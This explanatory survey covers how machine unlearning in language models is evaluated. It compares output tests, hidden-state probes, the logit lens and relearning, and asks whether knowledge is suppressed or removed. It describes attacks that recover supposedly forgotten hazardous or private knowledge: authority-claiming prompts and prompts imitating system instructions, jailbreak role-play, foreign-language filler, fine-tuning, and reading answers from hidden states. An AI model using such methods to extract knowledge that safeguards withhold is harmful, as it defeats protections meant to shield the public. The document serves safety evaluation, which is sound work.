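# Testing whether a language model has forgotten: outputs, hidden states, weights and relearning

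## Unlearning, and the difference between hiding and removing knowledge

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its training had never included certain material. Privacy law first motivated the idea. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover models as well as databases, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reading is still open to dispute. Researchers have since proposed unlearning for copyrighted books and for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. Unlearning such dangerous knowledge is a safety measure, and a developer who relies on it needs to know whether it worked. Questioning the model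 is not enough to establish this, because a model can hold a fact that it no longer states.

### The never-taught reference

Unlearning starts with a forget set, the text the model should lose, and a retain set, the text it should keep. In the textbook case, the two sets make up the full training data, and the ideal result is the model produced by running the original training procedure $A$ from scratch on the retain set $D_r$ alone. This model, called the never-taught reference, has weights $A(D_r)$ that the forget set did not influence. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls such retraining exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning methods aim for a similar model without retraining, and they account for nearly all the work on large language models.

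The reason is cost. Retraining discards everything the developer spent on the first run, and deletion requests arrive at different times. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people whose requests come 31 days apart under a rule that allows 30 days for each, so the developer cannot wait and handle both together. Cheaper exact methods split the training data into parts and save intermediate versions of the model, so that a deletion means repeating only some of the training. But a developer has to plan for this before training starts, and Bogen and colleagues point out that such a scheme cannot be added to a finished model like Meta's Llama 3 405B.

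One weakness of the reference is that somebody must decide what belongs in the forget set. That is easy for one person's medical record but hard for a subject like virology, where relevant facts are scattered over millions of documents. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that, in practice, the forget set need not come from the training data; it can be a sample of text that characterises the target. Leaving material out of training also does not always stop a model from learning about its subject. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator that can draw Mickey Mouse even though its training data held no copyrighted pictures of him, only personal photographs in which the character happened to appear. A model that matches the reference therefore keeps no trace of the forget set, but it may still be able to produce the unwanted content.

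### How the common methods work

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the correct next word more probable. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of these adjustments on the forget set, so each step makes the answers in that set less probable, in the hope of undoing the original learning. Used alone, it tends to ruin the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that general ability soon fell to zero and the output turned to gibberish. They attribute this to updates that do not weaken once the model has stopped giving the answer.

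Gradient difference trains the model to get worse at the forget set while still training it normally on the retain set. It minimises $L_{GA} + \lambda L_r$, where $L_{GA}$ is the reversed loss on the forget set, $L_r$ is the normal training loss on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_r$.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) updates the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, but shrinks the step as the answer to be forgotten becomes less likely. Let $r$ be the probability the model now gives that answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The loss for the answer is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^{\beta})$, and differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start, $r=1$ and the multiplier is 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Lee and colleagues use, the multiplier is still about 0.67 when the answer has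 a thousandth of its old probability, and about 0.18 at one ten-billionth (less extreme than it sounds for an answer many words long). Zhang and colleagues proved that the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) warn that much of the probability NPO takes from an answer can go to paraphrases of it, which matters for testing.

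RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, targets the model's internal vectors rather than its answers. It trains a few layers to turn their vectors for forget-set text into one fixed random vector, scaled by a constant, and penalises any change from the original vectors for retain-set text. Later layers then receive noise whenever the text concerns the subject to be forgotten.

### What the benchmarks contain

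Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, name TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three most cited and used benchmarks. They differ in whether anyone can build a reference model that was never taught the material to be forgotten, and this difference is important for later comparisons.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 fictional authors invented by GPT-4, which also wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Researchers fine-tune a model, meaning they train a finished model further, on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore produce the reference easily, and with little compute, by fine-tuning a fresh copy on the remaining authors. This setup is less realistic, because a model may not store facts it learned last,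 from one small dataset, in the same way as facts from its main training.

MUSE uses BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. Three of its six criteria cover what a data owner would want, which is that the model doesn't copy the text verbatim, doesn't know its content, and shows no sign of having been trained on it. The other three cover what a company running the model would want, which is that the model keeps its general ability and that the method works on large forget sets and for repeated requests. MUSE too comes with a retrained model for comparison.

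WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the safety benchmark. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues commissioned 3,668 multiple-choice questions from experts, at a cost of more than $200,000. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover material close to hazardous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive items, hence "proxy". Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Experimenters apply unlearning to an ordinary, publicly available model, and the reference for that model does not exist unless someone repeats its whole training on filtered data. They have to use chance accuracy instead, which is a poor substitute because a model trained without any virology could still eliminate some wrong options using general biology.

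### One fact on its way through a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers in those layers. The hidden state is the vector of numbers the model computes for a token at a given layer. Unlike the weights, it changes with the prompt.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes work on athletes' names that suggests roughly how a model completes the prompt "Serena Williams plays the sport of". In the first layers, attention heads, which move information between tokens, gather the full name at the token "Williams". Feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, then add what the weights associate with that name to that token's hidden state, including a direction that represents tennis. In later layers, the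 name's hidden state and the relation "plays the sport of" reach the last token of the prompt, where attention heads pick out the sport. A final output step converts the last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, and "tennis" gets the highest probability.

Experiments support the middle part of this account. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) overwrote the subject's hidden states with versions from early layers, before the model had enriched them. This cut the rate at which later layers extracted the answer by up to 50%, while overwriting other tokens had a weaker effect. However, the components' roles are less distinct than this account suggests, since *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that feed-forward blocks also take part in the extraction.

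The fact therefore exists both in the weights, which let the model get from the name to the sport, and in the hidden states for this prompt, which contain the sport itself several layers before the model outputs a word.

### Two states with the same answers

Suppose a developer unlearns the fact and the model answers "golf". The knowledge may only be suppressed, meaning that it remains in the model but no longer reaches its ordinary outputs. For example, the early layers might still attach tennis to the name while a small change in later layers blocks it. Or the knowledge may have been removed, meaning that nobody can recover it more easily than from a reference model that was never taught it. The comparison is needed because anyone can teach any model that Williams plays tennis, so recovering the fact doesn't by itself show that the unlearned model still held it.

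The usual formal definition of unlearning does not distinguish hiding knowledge from removing it. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) define the goal as making the unlearned model's output distribution as close as possible to the reference model's. A model could meet that goal on every prompt anyone tries and still have knowledge of tennis in its weights. Ren and colleagues instead classify methods by intention, with gradient ascent and NPO aimed at removal and RMU only at suppression, but they add that no theory guarantees gradient ascent removes anything. Li and colleagues, who introduced RMU, present it as removing hazardous knowledge. Shankar and colleagues describe a middle level between hiding and removal, where knowledge is weaker inside the model but partly recoverable. That seems to fit many real cases, which is a reason to prefer tests that return a quantity over pass-or-fail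 tests.

Each family of tests would look for the link between Williams and tennis differently. An output test uses only the model's answers or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. The tester rephrases the question, offers four sports to choose from, or checks whether "tennis" still gets more probability than "golf" when the model replies with neither. If none of these attempts recovers the fact, it may be gone, or the tester may have missed the right wording.

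Weight-based tests require access to the model itself. For a linear probe, the tester trains a simple classifier to identify the sport from the hidden states of other athletes' names, then applies it to "Williams". The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. If "tennis" is the top prediction at layer 20 but has disappeared by layer 30, something is suppressing it. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) treats near-zero probabilities across the layers as evidence that its method removed knowledge. This inference is weaker because the lens can detect only answers already in a form the output step can use. The lens also examines what the model computes on a prompt, not what its weights would allow after a little training.

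Activation patching intervenes on hidden states instead of only reading them. The tester runs the original model on "Tiger Woods plays the sport of", but replaces its hidden state at the name with the unlearned model's hidden state for "Williams". If the original model now answers "tennis", the unlearned model was still producing the information but failing to use it. A cruder test measures how far the weights moved during unlearning, on the suspicion that a small change cannot have erased much.

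Relearning tests come closest to the definition of removal. Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn the sports of 200 athletes. The tester fine-tunes the model on 100 of them and asks about the other 100, including Williams. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post by a co-author of the paper behind this design, explains that fine-tuning gets the model to try to answer, and that if the facts are truly independent, right answers about the held-out athletes must come from knowledge still in the model. In the paper's experiments, most of the forgotten facts came back. Independence takes some care, because tennis is a common sport and a model that had learned nothing about Williams would sometimes guess it.

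### What an adversary can reach

How much the difference between suppression and removal matters depends on who is trying to get the knowledge out, and with what.

An adversary who has only prompt access can type text and read the replies, sometimes with token probabilities. Suppression can be enough against this adversary, provided it holds up under determined and inventive questioning.

An adversary who can fine-tune a model through a service can upload training examples and use the altered model, but never sees the weights. This access makes relearning possible. The provider can still inspect the uploads, and Li and colleagues suggest that it could also apply unlearning again after the customer's fine-tuning and before serving the model.

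An adversary who has the model's weights, whether published or stolen, can do everything a tester can: read hidden states, edit them, and retrain the model for as long as money allows, with nobody watching. With enough effort, the adversary can then recover whatever knowledge remains in the model.

Shankar and colleagues divide adversaries slightly differently, into the customary black-box, grey-box and white-box types. Their grey-box adversary knows the model's design or knows that unlearning took place. They report that most published evaluations assume an adversary who can only send prompts. They judge that suppression is an adequate defence against verbatim copying of protected text, but that hazardous knowledge requires the model to be equivalent to one that was never taught it. No method they reviewed reliably achieves this equivalence.

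A developer has to judge an unlearned model before release, but an adversary attacks it afterwards, perhaps with better tools. Which test can show the developer what that adversary could recover?

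## Tests that check what the model says

Output tests are the least resource-intensive way to check what information a model retains. They give the model a fixed list of prompts and score its multiple-choice letters, its written answers or the probabilities it assigns to either.

### Multiple-choice accuracy

WMDP questions have four options, and the model doesn't have to write an answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains that the scorer takes the option with the highest predicted probability as the model's answer, then calculates the share of correct answers. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) follows the usual interpretation that a lower share means more forgetting, down to the 25% expected from guessing.

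A model that guesses at random on about 1,270 biology questions will usually score between 22.6% and 27.4%, so a score of 27% is consistent with guessing, but 30% probably reflects some knowledge. Some of the questions are also harmless. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters reviewed 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. The paper's model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% on the whole cybersecurity test before unlearning. If it then guessed on the dangerous questions, it would score about 30% by keeping its 58% accuracy on the harmless ones, or 37% by answering all of them correctly. A cybersecurity score of 25% may therefore mean that the method destroyed harmless knowledge too.

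Scoring a model by the letter it picks can mislead, because the model may favour the right answer and still fail to pick its letter. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which researchers scored answer texts instead of letters. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the WMDP-cyber questions they had once got right.

### Overlap with the true answer

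For open questions, the model writes an answer and the scorer compares it with the true answer. The standard measure is ROUGE-L recall, which finds the longest series of words that appears in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the true answer.

One of TOFU's true answers is the ten-word sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that writes the same sentence with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction" gets the fact wrong but matches eight of the ten words and scores 0.8. A model that replies only "historical fiction" is right but scores 0.2. Dorna and colleagues warn of this effect on TOFU, whose answers are wordy. The effect is smaller on MUSE, because GPT-4 wrote its questions and was told to keep each answer to a short phrase copied from the source text. GPT-4 was also told to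 avoid questions that could be answered from common knowledge alone.

The target for ROUGE should also be the score of a model that was never taught the material, which is well above zero. Maini and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU before it had seen any of the fictional authors, and 0.98 after fine-tuning. The smaller Phi-1.5 scored 0.44 and 0.87. A model that scores close to zero may be refusing or writing gibberish. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) compared ROUGE-L with human judgements on 360 queries and found poor agreement. A second language model, acting as judge and given the question and the true answer, agreed with the humans almost perfectly. Switching to this judge changed the ranking of unlearning methods.

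Extraction strength measures how little of the answer the tester has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) writes it as $1 - k/T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $k$ is the smallest number the tester has to supply. If the model needs the first five tokens of a 20-token answer to complete the rest, its extraction strength is 0.75. A related score, exact memorization, counts how often the model's top prediction is the next true token, given the true text up to that point. Both scores depend on exact wording, so they suit copyrighted text better than facts, which a model can express in many ways.

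### Truth ratio and forget quality

ROUGE depends on the one answer the model writes. If unlearning pushes the true answer from first place to second, ROUGE can fall sharply while the model still rates the truth far above most alternatives. Maini and colleagues designed the truth ratio to catch this. For each question $q$, the tester supplies a paraphrase of the correct answer, $\tilde{a}$, and five wrong answers, $\hat{a}_1$ to $\hat{a}_5$, which keep the same template. For Montenegro, one of the wrong answers gives her genre as romance. The model writes nothing. The tester reads off the probability it gives each answer and computes

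$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

where $|a|$ is an answer's length in tokens. The exponents turn each probability into an average per token, so that long answers don't lose merely by being long. The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model saw. A ratio well below 1 means that the model still prefers the truth, while a ratio near 1 means that it has little preference. (Dorna and colleagues use a rearranged version that rises with knowledge, so papers' truth ratios are not always comparable.)

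A never-taught model won't score exactly 1 on every question, because some wrong answers sound more natural than others. Forget quality therefore compares the unlearned model with the never-taught reference. The tester computes the truth ratio for every forget-set question on both models, then plots each model's ratios as a cumulative curve showing the share of questions below each value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest vertical gap between the curves and returns a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

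A large p-value is the good result here, unlike in most research. If it is below 0.05, the test distinguishes the unlearned model from the reference, and the method has failed. When Maini and colleagues compared a model trained on all 200 authors with one that had never seen the forget set, the p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. None of the four baseline methods in their paper scored above 0.05 on the smallest forget set, which covers two authors and 40 questions. Results improved quickly, and by June 2024 *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported 0.99 on the same task.

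A forget quality of 0.99 means only that the test detected no difference, not that the model has forgotten 99% of the material or has forgotten it with 99% probability. A test with few questions can miss large differences. With 40 questions, the two curves have to differ by about 30 percentage points before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 400, about 10 points are enough.

### Membership inference

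Even if a model cannot answer questions about a person, privacy law may also require that no one can tell the person's data was in the training set. A membership inference test checks whether someone could. The tester collects texts from the forget set and similar texts that the model was not trained on, and scores each by the model's confidence on it. The simplest score is the model's average loss on the text, and a common variant, Min-K, uses only the least probable tokens. The result is an AUROC, the chance that the model is more confident on a random forget-set text than on a random unseen one.

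An AUROC of 0.5 would be ideal if the two collections were perfectly matched, but they rarely are. MUSE's PrivLeak score therefore compares the model's AUROC with that of the never-taught reference, and a score of zero is best. The score can miss zero in either direction, because pushing answer probabilities below the never-taught level also makes the deleted text identifiable. Membership inference is useful for deletion requests but less useful for hazardous knowledge, where the developer cares about what the model can explain, whichever documents taught it.

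### How well the scores track knowledge

Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics by training 30 small Llama models on TOFU's forget-set facts, presented in varied forms, and 30 on similar data without those facts. The first column below gives each metric's AUROC, which measures how reliably it scored models trained on the facts above models that weren't.

The other columns come from about 400 unlearned models. For each metric, the team kept only the models that remained useful and seemed by that metric to have forgotten. The team rounded the weights of these models to 4 bits, which should not bring back lost knowledge, and separately retrained the models on the forget set. A low figure for rounding means the knowledge score jumped after rounding. A low figure for retraining means the unlearned models regained the material much faster than the never-taught reference learned it, so their earlier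 low score was misleading.

| Metric | Tells taught from untaught | Stable after rounding | Stable after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

The truth ratio is the best of these measures at recognising a model that was never taught the facts, but among the worst at identifying unlearned models that will relearn them quickly. This is probably because the 60 models in the first comparison had either learned the facts normally or not at all. None had been through an unlearning method, which can lower a score without removing the knowledge it is supposed to measure. Extraction strength has the best overall balance, but its score of 0.68 still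 leaves many models that appear to have forgotten the facts but haven't.

The ranking of metrics also changes with the setting. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated the evaluation for 13 metrics on a model that takes images as well as text. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison separated taught from untaught models best, and the truth ratio did worse than the plain probability of the answer. Fill-in-the-blank and classification questions did poorly.

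### Asking in other ways

All these scores depend on which questions the tester asks. Maini and colleagues suggested that unlearning might change a model's answers only close to the queries used in training, and TOFU's original evaluation could not detect this because it reused the training questions. Dorna and colleagues switched to paraphrased questions for that reason. They also cite work by Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland in which simple paraphrasing raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold.

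Testers have since developed harder variants. They reword the question, translate it, remove technical terms, surround it with irrelevant text, or change the required answer format. They also use adversarial prompts to try to overcome the model's refusal, for example by giving it a role to play or starting its reply for it.

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, applied many of these variants to eight unlearning methods across three model families, using WMDP's biology questions. They recorded the letter the model wrote, the letter with the highest raw score (or logit), and the accuracy of linear probes on the hidden states. The second measure is meant to catch a model that knows the answer but refuses or rambles instead of giving a letter.

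On the unaltered questions, RMU and ELM (erasure of language memory) each lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 66.5% to about 30%, but the resulting models behaved differently. After ELM, the model nearly always replied with a valid letter and was usually wrong. After RMU, it produced a valid letter on only about 40% of the questions, and on those it was right about 39% of the time. On the rest, its highest-scoring letter was right 25% of the time, which is chance. So the model showed no knowledge of the right letter when its reply was malformed, but RMU seems to have left some knowledge intact on the questions that the model still answered with a valid letter.

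Altered prompts restored much of the ELM model's accuracy, but produced no comparable recovery with the other seven methods. Placing unrelated filler text in another language before the question raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%, most of the way back to the original. Filler in two other languages raised it to about 39%. Mistral and Llama 3 models treated with ELM showed the same effect, with accuracies between 47% and 59%. With the most effective filler, probes could also read the answers from the ELM model's hidden states, whereas they found nothing meaningful in the RMU model at any layer.

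RMU and TAR (a method designed to resist later tampering) therefore held up in this study. However, TAR's models also did worse on a 100-question test of general knowledge, with about 47% to 50% correct, against 61% for one of the other methods on the same base model. These figures are rough because the test is so short, but Jang and colleagues suggest that some of the robustness may come from a general loss of ability. RMU's result applies only to prompts, because the knowledge comes back after fine-tuning.

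Testers can perhaps learn more from ELM's failure than from the ranking. The ELM model on Zephyr scored about 33% or less when the questions were rewritten as poems or conversations, and no higher than 37% when they were translated. A tester could have tried all of these, concluded that the method was sound, and missed the one odd manipulation that worked, because nothing in the earlier results pointed to it.

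### High forget quality and successful attacks

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has the largest reported gap between a model's standard score and its score under attack. The researchers taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about all the authors in TOFU, then applied six unlearning methods. Four fine-tune the model: NPO, a simplified version of it (SimNPO), RMU, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. The other two, ICUL and SPUL, add to the prompt and leave the weights unchanged.

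NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored between 0.919 and 0.999 on forget quality for all three sizes of forget set. RMU was less consistent, ranging from 0.466 to 0.765. ICUL's forget quality fell from 0.405 with 40 questions to 0.088 with 200 and 0.006 with 400. The paper describes the prompt-based methods as collapsing as the forget set grows.

The fall in ICUL's p-values seems to come at least partly from the larger samples, which make a difference easier to detect. Converted back into gaps between the two curves, the p-values give about 20 percentage points with 40 questions, 12.5 with 200, and 12 with 400, so ICUL did not move further from the reference. NPO's p-value of 0.919 on 40 questions also corresponds to a gap of 12.5 points, the same gap that gave ICUL 0.088 on 200 questions. The high scores on the smallest forget set are therefore weak evidence of a match with the reference. NPO's match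 on 400 questions is real, because the gap there was under 4 points.

The team then attacked the four fine-tuning methods on the smallest forget set. A separate language model wrote eight types of adversarial prompts for each of the 40 questions and revised the prompts that failed. A judge model compared each reply with the true answer and gave the reply a leakage score from 0 to 1. The attack success rate is the share of replies that scored above 0.2.

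| Method | Forget quality | Average attack success | Range over the eight prompt types |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% to 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% to 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% to 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% to 95.0% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – |

Taken at face value, the results show that unlearning barely helped. Prompts that claimed authority or imitated system instructions worked best, with success rates of at least 82.5% against every unlearning method. Multiple-choice prompts worked least well, so WMDP, which relies on multiple choice, may miss knowledge that other prompts would recover. However, the lower success rate may partly reflect the scoring, because a short reply gives the judge less text to match with a full-sentence answer.

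The rate probably overstates how much knowledge survived. A threshold of 0.2 is low, and a human annotator who checked ten replies without seeing the scores agreed with the judge on only seven. In one of the other three, the model invented incorrect occupations for both of an author's parents, yet the reply received a leakage score of 0.739. The judge's scores correlate closely with ROUGE-L (0.924), but this is limited reassurance because ROUGE scores can easily be high when two texts share a template.

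A bigger omission is that the study reports no attack on a model that was never taught about the authors, although it does compare the attacked models with one that had no unlearning. A never-taught model would get some answers right by guessing, so without that baseline nobody can tell how much of the 72.8% is memory. The paper's main example of a successful attack is a prompt that led the SimNPO model to name Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author whose surname is Al-Kuwaiti, which a model could guess from the name.

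In another of the audited replies, the NPO model reproduced, word for word, a 27-word sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing, which it could not have guessed. The study therefore shows that a model can score high on forget quality and still have knowledge that a prompt can extract, but it doesn't establish how common this is.

Plain questions in other languages recovered much less. Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages and counted a reply as a leak if its ROUGE-L score passed 0.3. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) did. German had the highest rate, at 10% for every method, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. They caution against comparing this directly with the attack success rate, since both the prompts and the measure differ. ROUGE-L is also a doubtful measure here because it depends on word overlap. If the scorer compared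 replies in Arabic or Japanese with English answers, the overlap would be close to zero whatever the model revealed. Still, Jang and colleagues also found that translation recovered little, using multiple-choice questions that don't have this problem.

RMU did worst in one study and did well in the other. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. One used invented facts that the model had just learned by fine-tuning and asked mostly for written answers, while the other used knowledge the model had gained in its main training and asked it to choose a lettered answer. A method's record on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

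### What a pass establishes

Passing an output test shows only that the model did not reveal the tested facts in reply to the tested prompts. If the prompts were a random sample of what users type, 300 prompts without a leak would put the leak rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But that bound holds only for prompts like those in the sample, and an adversary looks for prompts that are unlike them. For example, the filler text that defeated ELM would hardly ever appear in ordinary use.

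Many of these scores also use only the model's single most probable reply. If a model gives the forgotten answer one time in ten, its most probable reply may never contain that answer, but a user who asks 50 times will almost certainly see it.

The other reason for failure is that a method can end up fitted to the test, even when researchers act in good faith. They try many settings and keep the version with the best scores (Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 trials per method), so the process favours whatever improves the score, whether or not the model has lost the knowledge. Breaking the model is one way to improve it. *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026) describes a case from Hefei University of Technology, where researchers applied an existing unlearning method to a model that takes images and text. When asked which city a person lived in, the model repeated one word, and it gave the same word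 when asked for the hair colour visible in a photo. It leaked nothing, so it would have scored well on a test that counted only leaks. The team's own benchmark scores coherence separately and includes questions that can be answered from the picture alone. Dorna and colleagues similarly run a classifier that detects gibberish.

Output tests are still needed despite these limitations. They take little enough compute to repeat after every change to a model. An outside auditor can run many of them without access to the model's weights, although the truth ratio and membership inference require token probabilities that a service may not return, and forget quality requires a reference model that was never taught the material. Output tests also directly measure what an adversary who can only send prompts could get from the model.

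A developer learns more from a failed output test than from a passed one. If a model recites a sentence it was supposed to forget, and a model never taught that sentence could not have guessed it, the knowledge is still there, whatever later tests show. It therefore makes sense to run output tests first and reject the methods that fail before spending money on tests that need the weights.

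## Tests that read the model's hidden states

A tester who has a model's weights can record its hidden states while it processes prompts. Linear probes and the logit lens test whether the fact is still readable in these states. Testers also use several measures of similarity and distance to estimate how far unlearning has moved the hidden states, but neither a small movement nor a large one reliably shows whether they still contain the fact.

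### Training and scoring a linear probe

Suppose a developer has tried to make a model forget which sport Serena Williams plays. The tester picks a layer and a token, such as layer 15 and the last token of the athlete's name, and runs the unlearned model on prompts that name several hundred other athletes. For each athlete, the tester records the hidden state $h$ and the real sport. A linear classifier, called a probe, gives each sport $k$ the score $w_k \cdot h + b_k$ and predicts the sport with the highest score. Training adjusts the vectors $w_k$ and the offsets $b_k$ to make the predictions match the real sports as well as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The tester then measures the probe's accuracy on hidden states not used in training. Testers usually train a separate probe for each layer, because a fact may be readable in the middle layers but not the last.

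Testers keep the classifier simple because a large network trained on the hidden states might work out the answer from related information. But even a linear probe can memorise its training labels. A hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can almost always fit any labels for 200 athletes, including random ones. Its accuracy on the athletes in its training data is therefore no evidence that the model still knows their sports. Accuracy on test data can mislead for the same reason. If the tester collects ten sentences about each athlete, trains on seven and tests on three, every athlete in the test data also appears in the training data, so the probe can succeed by recognising a name and returning the sport that the tester supplied for it.

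A control task measures how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising. The tester assigns each athlete a false sport at random, uses it as the label in all ten sentences about that athlete, and trains an identical probe on these labels. The model cannot contain these random assignments, so any accuracy above chance comes from the probe memorising them. If the real probe scores 90% and the control probe 85%, very little of the 90% is evidence about the model.

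The other precaution is to test on held-out entities, which here are athletes who don't appear in the probe's training data. Random labels follow no pattern, so the control probe can only guess at these athletes. If the real probe does better than chance, the model's hidden states for athletes who share a sport must have something in common, though it may not be the sport itself. Names give clues to nationality, and a probe could learn that Norwegian names often belong to skiers. To rule this out, the tester has to train the same kind of probe on a never-taught reference model and compare its accuracy with that of the probe on the unlearned model.

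### The logit lens and the first extraction attacks

The logit lens involves no training. Each layer adds its result to the hidden state it receives, so the hidden state is a running total. At the end, the model multiplies the last total by a matrix $W_U$ with one row per token and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The lens does the same with the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

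$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, h^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Because the tester supplies no labels, there is nothing to memorise, though a probe can pick up some facts that the lens misses.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used the lens to try to recover facts that had supposedly been deleted from a model. They took 587 facts that the open model GPT-J could state correctly, each with a one-token answer, and deleted them one at a time with ROME, an editing method that rewrites a weight matrix in a single layer. After the edit, the model gave a meaningless reply. The attack collected 20 candidate answers from the intermediate layers, choosing either the most probable tokens or those whose probability changed most from one layer to the next, and succeeded if the true answer was among them. Patil and colleagues allowed several candidates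 because some adversaries can check their guesses, for example by trying passwords, or act on all of them at once.

The attack recovered 38% of the facts with 20 candidates and 18% with one. MEMIT, which spreads the edit over several layers, did worse. On a different set of questions, the lens recovered up to 89%. Some of these successes would be luck in any model, since 20 plausible candidates cover many of the likely answers when the answer is, for example, a country. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the 18%, because that attack had only one guess.

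Patil and colleagues then tried to defend against the lens by changing the edit so that it also flattened the probabilities at the intermediate layers. After this change, the lens recovered at most 2.4% of the facts. But an attack that only rephrased the question, without using hidden states, still recovered 28%, compared with 29% before the defence. The edit had hidden the facts from the lens without removing them. If the developer used the lens during unlearning, its failure to recover a fact is therefore weak evidence that the model has forgotten it.

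### Eight tests of a model made to forget Harry Potter

*Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, describes an early attempt to make a language model unlearn a whole subject. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on text in which generic words replaced the terms specific to the Harry Potter books. Their main measure, Familiarity, was GPT-4's rating of how well the model continued passages about Harry Potter. It fell by 77%. They released the model and invited others to look for remaining knowledge.

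Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran eight tests on the model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. In four of them, they tried to raise Familiarity by translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian, using jailbreak prompts, adding lines or summaries from the books to the prompt, and fine-tuning on excerpts. A fifth test used trivia questions, and a sixth used probes on the hidden states. The seventh compared the model with the original Llama told to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter, and the eighth checked whether the model had become worse on related subjects.

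All four attempts to raise Familiarity left it below the original model's, although most recovered some knowledge. On trivia questions, however, the unlearned model did almost as well as the original when choosing between two answers, and slightly better when writing a short one. Familiarity measures whether the model produces Harry Potter terms in running text, which the method had trained it not to do. The side-effects test showed that the model had also lost familiarity with English mythology, which it was not meant to forget.

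Lynch and colleagues trained probes to identify the right option in the two-option trivia questions. For easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original. Lynch and colleagues also tried probes trained without labels, which look for a direction that separates a statement from its opposite. These gave similar results, but such a probe can pick up some other feature that separates the pairs equally well.

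Here the hidden states added little to the trivia results, because the model could already give the answers in words. Some of the trivia may also have been outside the target of the unlearning. The leaks that Eldan and Russinovich themselves found were of Wikipedia-level knowledge, which they suspected came from training text other than the books.

### Measuring how far the hidden states moved

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models by how they arrange the same set of prompts. Let $X$ be a table of the original model's hidden states at one layer, with a row for each prompt, and let $Y$ be the same table for the unlearned model. After subtracting the average of each column, the tester computes $K_X = XX^\top$ and $K_Y = YY^\top$. Each entry of $K_X$ is the dot product of two prompts' hidden states, so $K_X$ records which prompts the model treats as similar. Then

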